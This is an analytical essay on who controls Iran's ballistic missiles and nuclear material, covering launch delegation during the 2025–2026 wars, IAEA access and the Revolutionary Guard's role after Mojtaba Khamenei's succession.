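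Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, meaning that 60 percent of it was the isotope uranium-235. A bomb needs about 90 percent. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms, in highly enriched form, is enough for one bomb. With further enrichment, the stock could supply about ten bombs.

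Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In September 2026, the UK government told the IAEA's board that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month, for the first time in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran then let inspectors visit the undamaged Bushehr power station twice. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November that these were the quarter's only inspections.

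There is also an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. The IAEA says it does not know the exact location, or whether there is nuclear material inside.

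The inspectors' loss of access also makes it harder to tell how much of the nuclear work the Guard controls. Before the war, they could see the uranium at sites that the civilian agency ran. If someone has since moved it, the Guard's protection corps would be an obvious choice to transport and hide it, but there is no public evidence that the corps did so.

Diplomats usually speak for Iran on these matters. The IAEA (2025) announced that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had signed terms in September 2025 for resuming inspections. A year later, Najafi (2026) addressed the agency's board as Iran's ambassador in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*.

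The Guard has the most influence in the group that decides nuclear policy. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that six senior officials had to agree on that policy. Four are current or former Guard officers, and Araghchi is believed to be another member. The group includes Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guard when it got its first missiles and is now secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. On 11 November he said Iran would not let "even a single particle" of enriched material leave the country. Two days earlier, Qatari diplomats had given the White House an Iranian proposal that would let inspectors return within two days of the United States accepting it. The two positions are compatible, since Iran could let inspectors check the uranium without giving it up.

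### Concentrated operation and divided production

The war explanation fits this arrangement best. The Guard, which already had crews and bases, kept operating the missiles, while production was split between its own wartime factories and the ministry created in 1989. Eisenstadt observes that Iran's military researchers often pursue several routes to the same weapon at once, which would lead to some duplication even without political rivalry.

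The coup explanation accounts for the Guard's hold on the longest-range missiles but not for the rest of the arrangement. Ghoshal says the revolutionary government transferred responsibility for strategic weapons to the Guard because it doubted the army's abilities and loyalty. This is hard to reconcile with the wartime evidence, because the army had no ballistic missile brigade to transfer. Defenders of the explanation could reply that the leadership withheld only the weapons that mattered most for deterrence, and that drones, short-range missiles and a cabinet seat were safe concessions.

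Distrust of the army is a weak explanation for why the Guard has kept the missiles in recent years. Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator with Iran, told Newsweek that he sees little ideological difference between the senior officers of the two forces, because Khamenei had made the key appointments in both since 1989. Bokhari believes that Khamenei had begun to build up the army late in his rule as a counterweight to the Guard. If he is right, giving the army a brigade of medium-range missiles would have been an obvious step. Khamenei appointed an army officer to head the General Staff but left the missiles with the Guard.

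That could mean he was unable to take them away, as those who think the Guard dominated him would expect. But if the Guard was dominant, it should also have wanted control of the factories, and army officers were running the defence ministry in 2019 and again when the 2026 war began. The Guard may not have cared who the minister was as long as the missiles arrived. Or Khamenei may have deliberately left production with the ministry so that he could cut off the Guard's supply. He weakened any such check by letting the Guard develop its own missiles, and the war has weakened it further. Strikes killed the defence minister, Nasirzadeh, and by May 2026 a Guard figure had replaced him.

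## Who can order a launch

The Guard has the missiles, the crews and some rocket factories of its own, but the Leader could still restrain it by reserving the decision to fire, as Saddam Hussein apparently did with Iraq's Scuds. The Guard's loyalty isn't enough to show whether Iran's Leader did the same. A ruler might let trusted officers fire without asking, or he might keep the decision himself because a loyal officer's mistake could start a war.

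A crew with a fuelled missile on a working launcher can usually fire it even if no one has authorised the launch. To prevent that, a ruler needs a physical obstacle, such as a lock on the weapon or a warhead stored elsewhere.

### When commanders get the ability to fire

Most research on this problem concerns nuclear weapons. Leaders want these weapons to fire whenever ordered and never otherwise, but measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. Officers who keep assembled weapons can retaliate after an enemy has killed the leader, but they can also fire by mistake or on their own initiative.

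In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, the political scientist Giles David Arceneaux classifies states by when leaders give soldiers the ability to fire. Researchers used to classify states by whether leaders did so at all, but Arceneaux argues that all of them must eventually, since soldiers do the firing.

| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders get the ability to fire | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
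| Warheads and missiles | Stored apart | Apart, but quick to assemble | Assembled |
| Electronic locks | Extensive | Present, but commanders can bypass them | Few or none |
| Main danger | An enemy kills the leaders before they give the order | A crisis escalates unintentionally | Accidental or unauthorised use |
| Example | India | Pakistan | Britain |

Arceneaux argues that three conditions shape how far a state delegates control of its nuclear weapons, including foreign and domestic threats. A state delegates more when a nearby enemy has much stronger conventional forces and can easily cross the ground between them, because it wants that enemy to fear early nuclear use. France, for example, gave its First Army the ability to use tactical nuclear weapons against a Soviet advance. Rulers centralise control when they face a domestic threat to the regime, such as a coup, a rebellion or mass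 protests. A state with only the foreign threat should therefore choose delegative control, one with only the domestic threat assertive control, and one with both conditional control.

His remaining condition, the military's autonomy, matters only when neither threat is present. Officers generally prefer delegation because it gives them custody of the weapons and freedom to plan, and an autonomous military is more likely to obtain it. In Britain the chiefs of staff won custody of the first nuclear weapons for the Royal Air Force. A review in the early 1960s confirmed that the prime minister alone could authorise their use, but left the forces able to fire if the political leadership was destroyed.

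Arceneaux also rejects the idea that rulers delegate to militaries they trust. Pakistan delegated more than India, even though India's military reliably obeys civilians and Pakistan's does not. So even if the Guard was completely loyal, we can't infer that its commanders were free to fire.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but these conditions still suggest what kind of launch control its rulers might want. They clearly face domestic threats. In January 2026 they killed thousands of people while crushing nationwide protests, according to the Hindustan Times. It is less clear whether they face a nearby, superior foreign enemy of the kind Arceneaux describes. The United States and Israel are far stronger in the air, but Israel has no border with Iran, and mountains protect much of the country from a ground invasion. His framework points to conditional control if American forces around the Gulf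 count as such an enemy, and to assertive control if they don't. Under either system, commanders could not order a launch on their own authority in peacetime.

### What carries over to conventional missiles

Shahram Chubin described Iran's version of the dilemma in *Command and Control in a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, a 2013 paper for the French research institute Ifri. He argued that if Iran got nuclear weapons, it would need to disperse them and decentralise command to survive a first strike, which already seemed a real and even imminent danger. But it would also need to prevent unauthorised use, a worry he linked to the Guard's growing role in making and carrying out security policy. Centralised command would make unauthorised use less likely but leave the weapons more exposed to a first strike.

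According to Eisenstadt, Iran could leave all its nuclear weapons unassembled, keep them all assembled at various levels of readiness, or keep a few ready and the rest unassembled. The third option would let Iran retaliate quickly while limiting how many weapons a rogue officer or saboteur could reach.

Arceneaux and Chubin both write about nuclear weapons, so only part of their reasoning applies to the missiles Iran has. The basic tension still applies. An enemy can stop the force from firing by cutting off Tehran if every missile commander needs an order from there, but if commanders can launch without one, any of them can start a fight that nobody in Tehran wanted.

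An unauthorised conventional missile might kill dozens of people and provoke retaliation, but it would not destroy a city as a nuclear one could, so a ruler can risk delegating more. He may have little choice in a long war, because he can't approve every launch for weeks on end. Conventional missiles don't normally have electronic locks, and there is less reason to store their warheads with another organisation, so he must rely mostly on orders, informers and the threat of punishment.

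Delegating launch authority also makes it harder to coordinate strikes. This matters more for conventional missiles, which often have to arrive together to overwhelm air defences, than for nuclear ones, where a single missile getting through may be enough. According to Mohan (2026), in *Mosaic Defence*, Pakistan centralised its conventional missiles under a new Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025, after a conflict with India exposed gaps in its forces.

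### January 2020: a planned strike and an accident

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of the Quds Force. Five days later the Aerospace Force, under Amir Ali Hajizadeh, fired ballistic missiles at Ain al-Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed American troops.

Ali Khamenei almost certainly gave the order. *Iranian Military Structure and Defence Planning*, an annex to a Canadian government report, describes the normal procedure at the time for ordering the use of force. The Leader informed the Supreme National Security Council, which alerted the General Staff and the central headquarters, and they passed the order to the Guard or the army. The annex does not cover what happened that week, but the five-day delay fits this procedure because it gave the leadership plenty of time to deliberate, and nothing forced the missile crews to act sooner.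 Iran waited even longer in April 2024, when it attacked Israel nearly two weeks after an Israeli strike killed three Quds Force generals in Damascus. In both cases an intact leadership chose when to fire, so neither shows what the Guard could have done without an order.

A few hours after the strike on Ain al-Asad, a Guard air-defence crew near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, which had just taken off. All 176 people on board died. There is no good evidence that a senior leader ordered it. By Hajizadeh's account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for approval, and had about ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh accepted responsibility and called it human error. He had an interest in blaming one operator and a failed communications link rather than the way his force had prepared its crews. If his account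 is right, the operator was able to fire without the approval he needed.

The chain of command for air defence was also confusing. The crew belonged to Hajizadeh's force, while an army general, Abdolrahim Mousavi, headed the national air defence headquarters. The Canadian annex concludes that it is hard to say definitively who controlled Iran's airspace during a high alert.

For three days, Iran denied shooting down the plane. Hajizadeh said in 2022 that the Guard had known the cause from the first hour and that other organisations had refused to accept it. If he is right, commanders higher up the chain learned of the launch quickly, although they had not given permission to fire.

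The disaster is only weak evidence about who can order a ballistic missile launch. An air-defence crew may have seconds to stop an incoming weapon, so any military has to let it act quickly. A missile crew aiming at an air base can usually wait for an order, as the crews that fired on Ain al-Asad presumably did.

### June 2025: the commanders die and the Leader survives

On 13 June 2025 Israel struck an underground command centre and killed Hajizadeh and other Aerospace Force commanders. Khamenei was still alive, but that day's strikes also killed the head of each organisation between him and the missile crews.

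Iran nevertheless fired ballistic missiles at Israel that evening, less than a day after the first Israeli strikes. By the next day Khamenei had appointed Majid Mousavi, Hajizadeh's deputy, to lead the Aerospace Force. (He is not related in any known way to Abdolrahim Mousavi, the army general.)

Khamenei most likely gave the order. The appointment suggests that he could still communicate with the armed forces, and he had sometimes given orders directly to lower commanders. But Majid Mousavi could have acted on his own authority as deputy, or the crews could have followed a plan for an Israeli attack that Khamenei had approved earlier. The speed of the response doesn't show which of these happened, but it does show that the force could still fire within a day of its commander's killing.

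### The 2026 war: firing without a Leader

The strikes of 28 February 2026 killed Khamenei and the Guard's commander, Mohammad Pakpour. Iran had no Leader until 8 March, although a temporary council held most of the office's powers under the constitution. Iranian forces kept firing, and within a day they had hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States.

On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera, "What happened in Oman was not our choice," according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). He said military units were now independent and "somehow isolated", and were acting on general instructions given in advance. Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) reported that he meant only some units, but the words quoted in Arab Times contain no such limit.

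Araghchi's remark is the most direct official statement that Iran had pre-delegated authority to fire, but he was outside the chain of command and had an obvious reason to deny that Tehran had chosen to attack a friendly mediator. He also said the leadership had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If that warning went out after the war began, some units were less isolated than he suggested. He did not say which units he meant or whether they had ballistic missiles.

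A Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post (2026) carried a few days later gives him some support. It says the Guard expected to lose its leaders and so had delegated authority far down its ranks before the attack. Reuters spoke to six Iranian and regional sources close to the Guard, but the only claim it attributes to all six is that the Guard's role in decisions had grown. Deputy defence minister Reza Talaeinik said the same week that each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks down.

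Naming successors differs from pre-delegation because one person at a time still decides, and someone else takes over if he dies. If a first strike has an even chance of killing any given officer, a post with no named successor falls vacant half the time, while a post with three successors has nobody left only about 6 percent of the time. The risk is higher if they meet in the same bunker. Iran could therefore have made its command much harder to destroy without letting crews fire on their own.

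There is also evidence that central command survived. Majid Mousavi, who had led the Aerospace Force since June 2025, still commanded it after the strikes, so the crews had a superior who could give orders. In RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said that Iran's large barrages implied a working command system. On 2 April the Israeli military said that Iranian commanders were moving into mobile command posts because strikes had disabled their fixed ones, according to Iran International's *Israel says it struck IRGC ground forces base, mobile command post* (2026). The commanders would have had less reason to move if their units needed no direction. In May Mousavi said that his force was awaiting the order to fire.

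Who ordered the firing in March remains uncertain. Mousavi or the Guard's new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, may have directed most of the missile attacks while other units followed older instructions. In July, *Chaos in Iran’s chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) described competing diplomatic and military moves that still left it unclear who was directing Iran's response. By November, the Hindustan Times reported that missile launches would continue under a devolved chain of command if senior commanders died. That report refers to a future round of fighting, so it doesn't establish how the missile force worked in March.

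### Mosaic defence is mainly a plan for ground war

Many accounts of the 2026 war attribute the continued firing to "mosaic defence", a doctrine the Guard designed for a different problem. Its planners wanted to avoid the fate of Iraq's centralised army, which collapsed within about 26 days of the American invasion in 2003. According to The Soufan Center (2026), the Guard announced a decentralised command system in 2005 under the supervision of General Mohammad Ali Jafari. It then reorganised into provincial commands, starting around 2007 according to Mohan.

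Each provincial command has its own headquarters and can draw on the local Basij. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, told RFE/RL that the system was meant to help provincial Guard and Basij units resist an invading force and to let their commanders keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guard at United Against Nuclear Iran, a US advocacy group, adds that it was also meant to preserve the regime's authority in a province under attack. Resisting an invasion and keeping control of a province mainly require troops.

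Mohan writes that each provincial command has its own missiles and drones and permission to act on general instructions, and he credits these commands with continuing the launches in 2026. But he doesn't say which missiles they have, and his account rests largely on other commentary. The provincial commands are part of the Guard's ground organisation, while the Aerospace Force's al-Ghadir Missile Command operates the ballistic missiles. Evidence that a provincial general can order an ambush without asking Tehran therefore doesn't show that he can order a strike on Israel.

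The doctrine may still explain some of the firing. The Guard's ground force has its own strike weapons, and a provincial unit could perhaps have used drones or short-range missiles against a nearby country such as Oman. The doctrine explains large barrages of medium-range missiles at Israel much less well. Settling this would require knowing which unit fired each weapon and who controlled its stocks.

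Mohan finds no strong public evidence that Iran had ever rehearsed the whole system with the provinces cut off from Tehran. He reports that coordinated salvos gave way to sporadic launches as the war went on, which he considers a drawback of decentralisation. Attacks on launchers, stores and roads would also have made launches sporadic in a centrally commanded force.

### Whether the firing was disobedience

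Missile crews disobey when they receive an order to stop from someone entitled to give it and fire anyway. Iran kept firing after Khamenei died, but this does not show that crews disobeyed such an order. Khamenei would probably have wanted his soldiers to retaliate for the attack that killed him.

The attack on Oman is a better candidate, because Araghchi said the leadership had urged care in choosing targets. A commander may have ignored that warning or never received it, or it may have been too vague to rule out attacking an American facility in Oman. Iran also fired on Turkey on 4 March, three days after Araghchi spoke. Aarabi thought that increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might be a sign that command was breaking down. Reuters noted that they might also have been a deliberate attempt to show that attacking Iran would have global consequences, in which case the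 units were obeying orders that the foreign minister preferred not to defend.

In a scenario from Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026), a president announces a ceasefire but the firing continues. The Guard endorses his words but insists that all American bases in the region remain targets. The article interprets this as the command system working as intended, not as deceit. It is commentary, partly written as a scenario, so it isn't evidence of what the Guard did. The scenario is still useful for understanding authority, because a president alone can't order the Guard to stop, even if he sits on the temporary council that holds the Leader's powers. If the Guard ignored him, it would be undermining his policy without necessarily disobeying its commander-in-chief.

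The other possibility is that crews were obeying standing orders. Araghchi's statement and the Reuters report both support this, and it fits units that had lost contact with Tehran. But missiles would probably have kept flying whether crews were following standing orders, receiving new orders from Mousavi or acting on their own, so the continued firing is almost no evidence for one of these over the others. Independent action by the ballistic missile crews seems the least likely of the three, because their commander was alive and there is no known order that they could have defied.

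The way the firing stops would be more informative. If launches ended everywhere soon after an unwelcome order to cease fire, that would show that the crews had received and obeyed it. If one province or missile brigade kept firing, investigators would want to know whether its communications were working and whether its commander kept his job. The written instructions would be even more useful, particularly if they listed the permitted targets and when the permission expired.

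### The price of pre-delegation

Pre-delegation makes it harder for an enemy to disable Iran's missiles by killing the country's leaders. An enemy that knows this has less to gain from trying, so even a ruler who expects to be the target has reason to approve pre-delegation. But the arrangement also removes a check on the Guard. A Guard commander who wants to attack normally needs the Leader's agreement. Under pre-delegation, he only has to decide that the stated conditions have been met, and he may be the only person able to judge whether they have.

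The risk that someone will misuse the authority to launch grows with the number of commanders who hold it. Suppose thirty commanders have permission to fire, and each has a 1 percent chance of misusing it during a crisis. If these chances are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one will. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, whom Mohan quotes, calls the decentralised model a "double-edged sword" because it is harder for an enemy to destroy but also makes it harder for Tehran to coordinate its forces or de-escalate.

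A ruler can limit this risk without withdrawing local commanders' permission to return fire. He could let them fire only at the country that attacked, only for a few days, or only with some of their missiles. He could give them few reloads, though that would also weaken the deterrent. The attacks on Oman and Turkey suggest that Iran's limits were loose or that commanders misread them, unless Tehran wanted the attacks.

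Pre-delegation also gives Iran's leaders a reason, largely unrelated to the risk of a coup, to leave the missiles with the Guard. If a commander may have to decide on his own whether to attack another country, the Leader will want someone who shares his view of the enemy. India's example shows that a ruler can trust his commanders without delegating to them, but a ruler who does delegate will still care whether he can trust the commanders he chooses.

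Pre-delegation doesn't fit well with the coup explanation, which predicts that the Leader would keep the decision to fire for himself, at least until a war began. If Khamenei approved the delegation before the 2026 attack, he apparently feared an American or Israeli strike more than misuse by the Guard. Mohan says Khamenei authorised mosaic defence in 2005, but this doesn't show that he extended it to ballistic missiles. Reuters says only that the Guard had delegated authority down its own ranks. If the Guard did this without asking Khamenei, he had lost part of his control over the missiles before he died.

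Standing orders can also outlast the person who approved them. In August 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei made six military appointments in 48 hours. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, describes them as an effort to close gaps in the command. But new appointments do not by themselves cancel instructions that lower commanders already hold. To cancel those, the new Leader would have to reach the commanders and convince them that the new order really came from him.

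## Whether the Guard still obeys the Leader since the 2026 succession

Mojtaba Khamenei inherited command of the missiles in March 2026, along with any firing instructions his father had left. By early December he had still not appeared in public. Guard commanders promise to obey him, and he promotes them by written decree, but he is not known to have given an order that the Guard disliked, so nobody can say whether it would obey one. A handful of security chiefs, most of them Guard veterans, seem to make the biggest decisions among themselves.

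### From Ali Khamenei to Mojtaba

On 28 February Ali Khamenei was meeting senior security officials in a shelter beneath his Tehran compound when bombs hit. According to Ynet's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, an Israeli account, Mojtaba was in a garden further away. He survived, reportedly with severe shrapnel wounds, but the attack killed his wife and one of their sons. A temporary council took over the Leader's duties. The Jerusalem Post, citing Iran's state news agency, reported that those duties included appointing and dismissing military officials and declaring war.

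The Assembly of Experts, the body of 88 clerics that chooses the Leader, picked Mojtaba on 8 March. According to the official figures, 59 members attended and 49 voted for him, or 83 percent of those present and 56 percent of the whole assembly. Azarmehr doubts this account in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (2026). He writes for the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to the Islamic Republic. He sees only about thirty clerics, surrounded by empty chairs, in footage of the session that Guard-affiliated media released on 22 November. The footage is a few seconds long and edited, so it can't show how many people voted.

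There is better evidence that the Guard influenced the vote. Senior Iranian sources told Reuters in March that the Guard had pushed Mojtaba through because it expected him to be a more pliant version of his father, according to TimesLIVE's *Iran's new supreme leader remains out of sight* (2026). Some senior clerics and politicians objected that he lacked the religious standing for the office. Others disliked a son succeeding his father in a republic that had overthrown a monarchy.

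The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) names four men who reportedly pressured the assembly, in some cases by threatening members and their families: Ahmad Vahidi, Hossein Taeb, Mohammad Ali Jafari and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf. The Hindustan Times relays a claim that Taeb strong-armed the clerics. Reuters' sources are unnamed and the other two accounts are second-hand, so the details are uncertain. The Guard seems likely to have applied some pressure, since several reports agree on it and the men involved did well afterwards.

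Taeb had personal reasons to want Mojtaba as Leader. The two served in the same Guard battalion during the war with Iraq. Taeb ran the Guard's intelligence organisation from 2009 until 2022, when Ali Khamenei dismissed him after a failed plot against Israelis in Turkey and a series of Israeli assassinations in Iran. He is back in office under Mojtaba as head of the Basij.

Mojtaba missed his father's funeral in July, although three of his brothers attended. Officials say he stays hidden for his safety, which is plausible given how his father died. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) reports that he communicates in writing, most recently in a 26 November message for Basij Week. Senior Israeli officials told Ynet that rumours of his death were premature. An unnamed former Iranian official told Ynet that Mojtaba cannot write, that couriers carry his messages by hand and that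 no senior official has met him since he was wounded, but Iran's president says otherwise.

### The six men and the president's account

In late September President Masoud Pezeshkian told the American broadcaster CBS that six people from the security forces, parliament and government "reach any decisions through coordination", but he did not name them. Ali Alfoneh, a researcher at the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) in Washington, compared Iranian press reports with an official statement to work out the likely members. AGSI's *The Committee of Six and Strategic Decision Making in Iran* (2026) sets out his results, with five names and two possibilities for the sixth. The Hindustan Times names all six, drawn from the thirteen-member Supreme National Security Council. Reinhard Schulze, a scholar of Islam, gives a different list in the German magazine *Focus*, as summarised by the Romanian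 outlet Digi24 (2026).

| Man | Office | Guard background | Hindustan Times | AGSI | Schulze, in Digi24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsen Rezaei | Secretary of the Supreme National Security Council | Commander, 1981–1997 | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf | Speaker of parliament | Head of its air arm, 1997–2000 | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Ali Abdollahi | Chief of the General Staff | Former deputy head of its air arm | Yes | Likely | Yes |
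| Ahmad Vahidi | Commander of the Guard | First head of the Quds Force, from 1988 | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Masoud Pezeshkian | President | Civilian | Yes | Likely | No |
| Abbas Araghchi | Foreign minister | Civilian | Yes | Likely | No |
| Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei | Head of the judiciary | None reported | No | Possible | Yes |
| Hossein Taeb | Head of the Basij | Intelligence chief, 2009–2022 | No | No | Yes |

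Three Guard veterans appear on every list, and no list includes an officer of the regular army. The lists may differ on Pezeshkian and Araghchi because Pezeshkian was describing a committee that meets, while Schulze was estimating who has the most power. Schulze says nobody has shown that the six people he lists are a formal body.

The committee predates Mojtaba's rule, so the generals did not invent it to replace him, although it appears to have gained power in his absence. Araghchi said in July that it began after the June 2025 war as a committee on nuclear policy, led first by Ali Shamkhani and then by Ali Larijani, and that it sent its decisions to the Leader for approval. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*, Araghchi, who had never met Mojtaba, also said that its members settled matters on the spot during negotiations with the United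 States "because it was difficult to communicate with the top".

Pezeshkian's accounts of his access to the Leader have varied. On 7 May he said he had recently met him for nearly two and a half hours, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Pezeshkian discloses two-hour meeting with new Supreme Leader* (2026). On 21 July he said they were interacting more every day. In early August he called communication "very difficult at the moment", and in September he said they had met twice, the second time for more than seven hours. These statements could all be roughly true if he saw Mojtaba twice and otherwise relied on couriers. His admission that communication was difficult is the most credible, because a president gains nothing by saying he can't reach his superior.

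He also told state television in late August that Mojtaba had promised to accept any policy that three-quarters of the Supreme National Security Council supported, according to AGSI. Twelve of the thirteen members had voted for the memorandum of understanding that Iran and the United States signed in June. With thirteen members voting, a policy needs ten votes, so any four members can keep it below the threshold. The Guard men Rezaei, Ghalibaf, Abdollahi and Vahidi all have seats on the council, and together they could deny a policy the Leader's automatic approval, though he could presumably still approve it himself.

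### Appointments and promises of obedience

The case that the Guard still serves the Leader relies mainly on appointments and public promises. In August Mojtaba appointed Abdollahi, Vahidi, Taeb and other senior commanders by decree. In the decree for Vahidi, Mojtaba made him a major general and told him to prepare for "powerful offensive operations against the enemy". In November Majid Mousavi, the commander of the Aerospace Force, said his force was fully ready to carry out Mojtaba's orders, according to the state outlet Mehr News.

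Mousavi's promise is weak evidence that the Guard obeys the Leader, since a Guard that ruled through him would make the same promise. Vahidi's appointment is weak evidence too, because he already had the job. Iran International's *Khamenei fills six top military posts as key intelligence gaps persist* (2026) describes the decrees as partly formalising a command that had worked without them for months. It also reports that several sensitive intelligence posts still had no publicly named permanent chief.

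Rezaei had been on poor terms with Ali Khamenei for decades, and Khamenei let him hold policy jobs without much influence. Mojtaba brought him back as his personal military adviser, the first appointment of his rule, and later made him his representative on the Supreme National Security Council and its secretary. Taeb's promotion could be repayment for delivering the clerics' votes, but Rezaei is not among the four men who reportedly pressured the clerics. His rise therefore suggests that Mojtaba, or someone close to him, has different preferences from his father's and can act on them, though other commanders may also have wanted Rezaei.

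Some support for Mojtaba's involvement comes from the United States, an enemy of Iran. Gulf News' *Trump, Rubio say supreme leader taking bigger role* reports that in June the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told a Senate committee there were indications Mojtaba was "increasingly engaging at some level". American intelligence agencies may know more than journalists, but Washington was negotiating with Iran that month and had a reason to suggest that someone in Tehran could honour a deal.

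Even before the succession, the Guard could sometimes change the Leader's mind, and it could keep a president uninformed while obeying the Leader. According to Alfoneh's *Iran's Collective Strategic Decision Making*, Ali Khamenei usually approved what most of the council wanted, but he sometimes changed his mind under pressure from a minority, usually the Guard, and let it undermine the agreed policy. In his memoir, as summarised in Alfoneh's *Militarized*, the former foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif says that neither he nor the president knew about the decision to fire missiles at Ain al-Asad in January 2020, although the Guard had warned Iraq's prime minister hours earlier.

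### The Guard behind the Leader

Others think the Guard now gives the orders and Mojtaba's name makes them official. CENTCOM CSAG's *Iran After a Powerful Supreme Leader* (2026), written by officers in an analysis group at US Central Command, described much of this arrangement six weeks before the war and argued that effective power had already shifted to the Guard. In one of its scenarios, the Leader dies, the clerics quickly name a successor or a collective leadership, and the Guard takes real control behind them. The unnamed officers, who say they do not speak for the command, worked with the military of a government hostile to Iran, but they wrote before these events and so could not have been trying to explain them.

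The Guard has certainly prevailed over the president. In early March Pezeshkian apologised to the Gulf states for Iranian attacks and promised to restrain further ones, then partly retreated after hardliners and Guard-linked figures criticised him. The Wall Street Journal reported that Vahidi overruled him and Araghchi during talks in Pakistan. In May Iran International reported that Pezeshkian had offered to resign because hardliners were excluding his government from major decisions. In August he said he would stay and was "fully coordinated with the military forces", according to Iran International's *Iran's president denies plans to resign, vows to remain in office* (2026).

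However, in these episodes the Guard opposed civilian officials, not necessarily Mojtaba. The March apology came before he took office, and he may have agreed with Vahidi about the talks. Showing that the Guard rules through Mojtaba would require a case where it ignored his wishes.

The June memorandum also fits poorly with this view. The Jerusalem Post's *How will Mojtaba Khamenei hold onto power in a post-war Iran?* cites an unnamed source who said some people expected Guard hardliners to stage a coup to prevent a deal. Instead, the two presidents signed the memorandum and Mojtaba cautiously endorsed it. Since only one council member withheld support, most of the Guard men on the council must have voted for it. They may have wanted a pause in the fighting or expected the memorandum to fail, as it soon did. Either way, the Guard's leaders did not unite against diplomacy.

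The same report, drawing on unnamed officials quoted in other outlets, raised the possibility that Mojtaba would remove Vahidi to strengthen his own position. Two months later, Mojtaba promoted him. That could mean Mojtaba was too weak to remove Vahidi, or that the officials were wrong about what Mojtaba wanted.

### A cartel of security chiefs

Schulze describes a cartel of powerful groups that cooperate but keep separate interests, which he distinguishes from a classic military junta. He thinks its members use the Leader's religious authority to legitimise their agreements. He also calls the result a "shadow dictatorship", but cautions that public information is not enough to confirm who belongs to the inner circle, what each man does or how far Mojtaba takes part.

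Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London think tank, told the Hindustan Times that Iran now has "no clear, final arbiter". The newspaper reports that all six men must agree to the biggest decisions, such as whether to restart the war, but each has some freedom in his own area. Vahidi keeps order in the Guard, Ghalibaf runs parliament and Pezeshkian is left with the economy. Taeb, who is outside the group, controls much of domestic security.

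Guard veterans also disagree in public. Jafari has argued that Iran should not negotiate until Washington meets a long list of conditions. Ghalibaf said in September that Iran had to both fight and negotiate, and he criticised people who talk of war without a plan for ending it, according to AGSI's *With Mojtaba in Occultation, Qalibaf and Rezaei Articulate Iran's Terms*. Both men reportedly helped install Mojtaba six months earlier. US officials told Axios (2026) in August that disagreements inside the regime were growing. Those officials had an interest in saying so, but Ghalibaf's and Jafari's own statements also show a real dispute.

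The cartel view fits the evidence best, partly because it is flexible enough to allow for both cooperation and quarrels. It also leaves Mojtaba's role open. He has promised to accept a three-quarters vote, but he may be too weak to resist one, or he may have decided not to try to settle every argument while he is wounded and in hiding.

Whether the Guard rules alone or shares power in a cartel could matter for how the missiles are used. If it rules alone, Vahidi decides when to start a war. In a cartel, he would need the agreement of Ghalibaf, Rezaei and others, who no longer command troops. But Vahidi and Majid Mousavi control the missile crews, so needing the others' agreement would restrain the two men only as long as they valued the arrangement.

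### Whether this was a coup

The succession was not a coup, because a coup is by definition aimed at a sitting ruler. Foreign strikes had killed Ali Khamenei, and the temporary council's powers were due to end when the assembly chose a Leader. If Taeb and his colleagues threatened the clerics, that would make the vote corrupt and presumably illegal, but still not a coup.

Later events could still amount to a coup if commanders were holding Mojtaba against his will, or had removed him and kept issuing decrees in his name. There is no good public evidence of either, and the Israeli officials who now think he is alive would have had strong reason to publicise it.

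Middle East Forum's *A Quiet Coup in Iran?* uses "coup" more loosely and argues that Ali Khamenei had kept the Guard under clerical control. Alfoneh, who thinks Khamenei often gave way to the Guard, finds "little evidence of a creeping IRGC coup". He argues that the Guard prefers to dominate a shared government because ruling alone would make it solely responsible for military defeats and the failing economy. They disagree partly about how much control the Leader had in the first place. Alfoneh's account seems more convincing because it draws on memoirs by people who sat on the council, although Zarif was also settling scores with his rivals.

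Counterbalancing may have helped prevent an ordinary coup. For eight days Iran had no Leader, and many of its top commanders were dead. A general who wanted to seize Tehran would rarely get a better chance, but no army unit is known to have tried. The Guard's troops in the cities gave officers a good reason not to, and so did the war, which any general who took power would have had to fight. Eight days in one country is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

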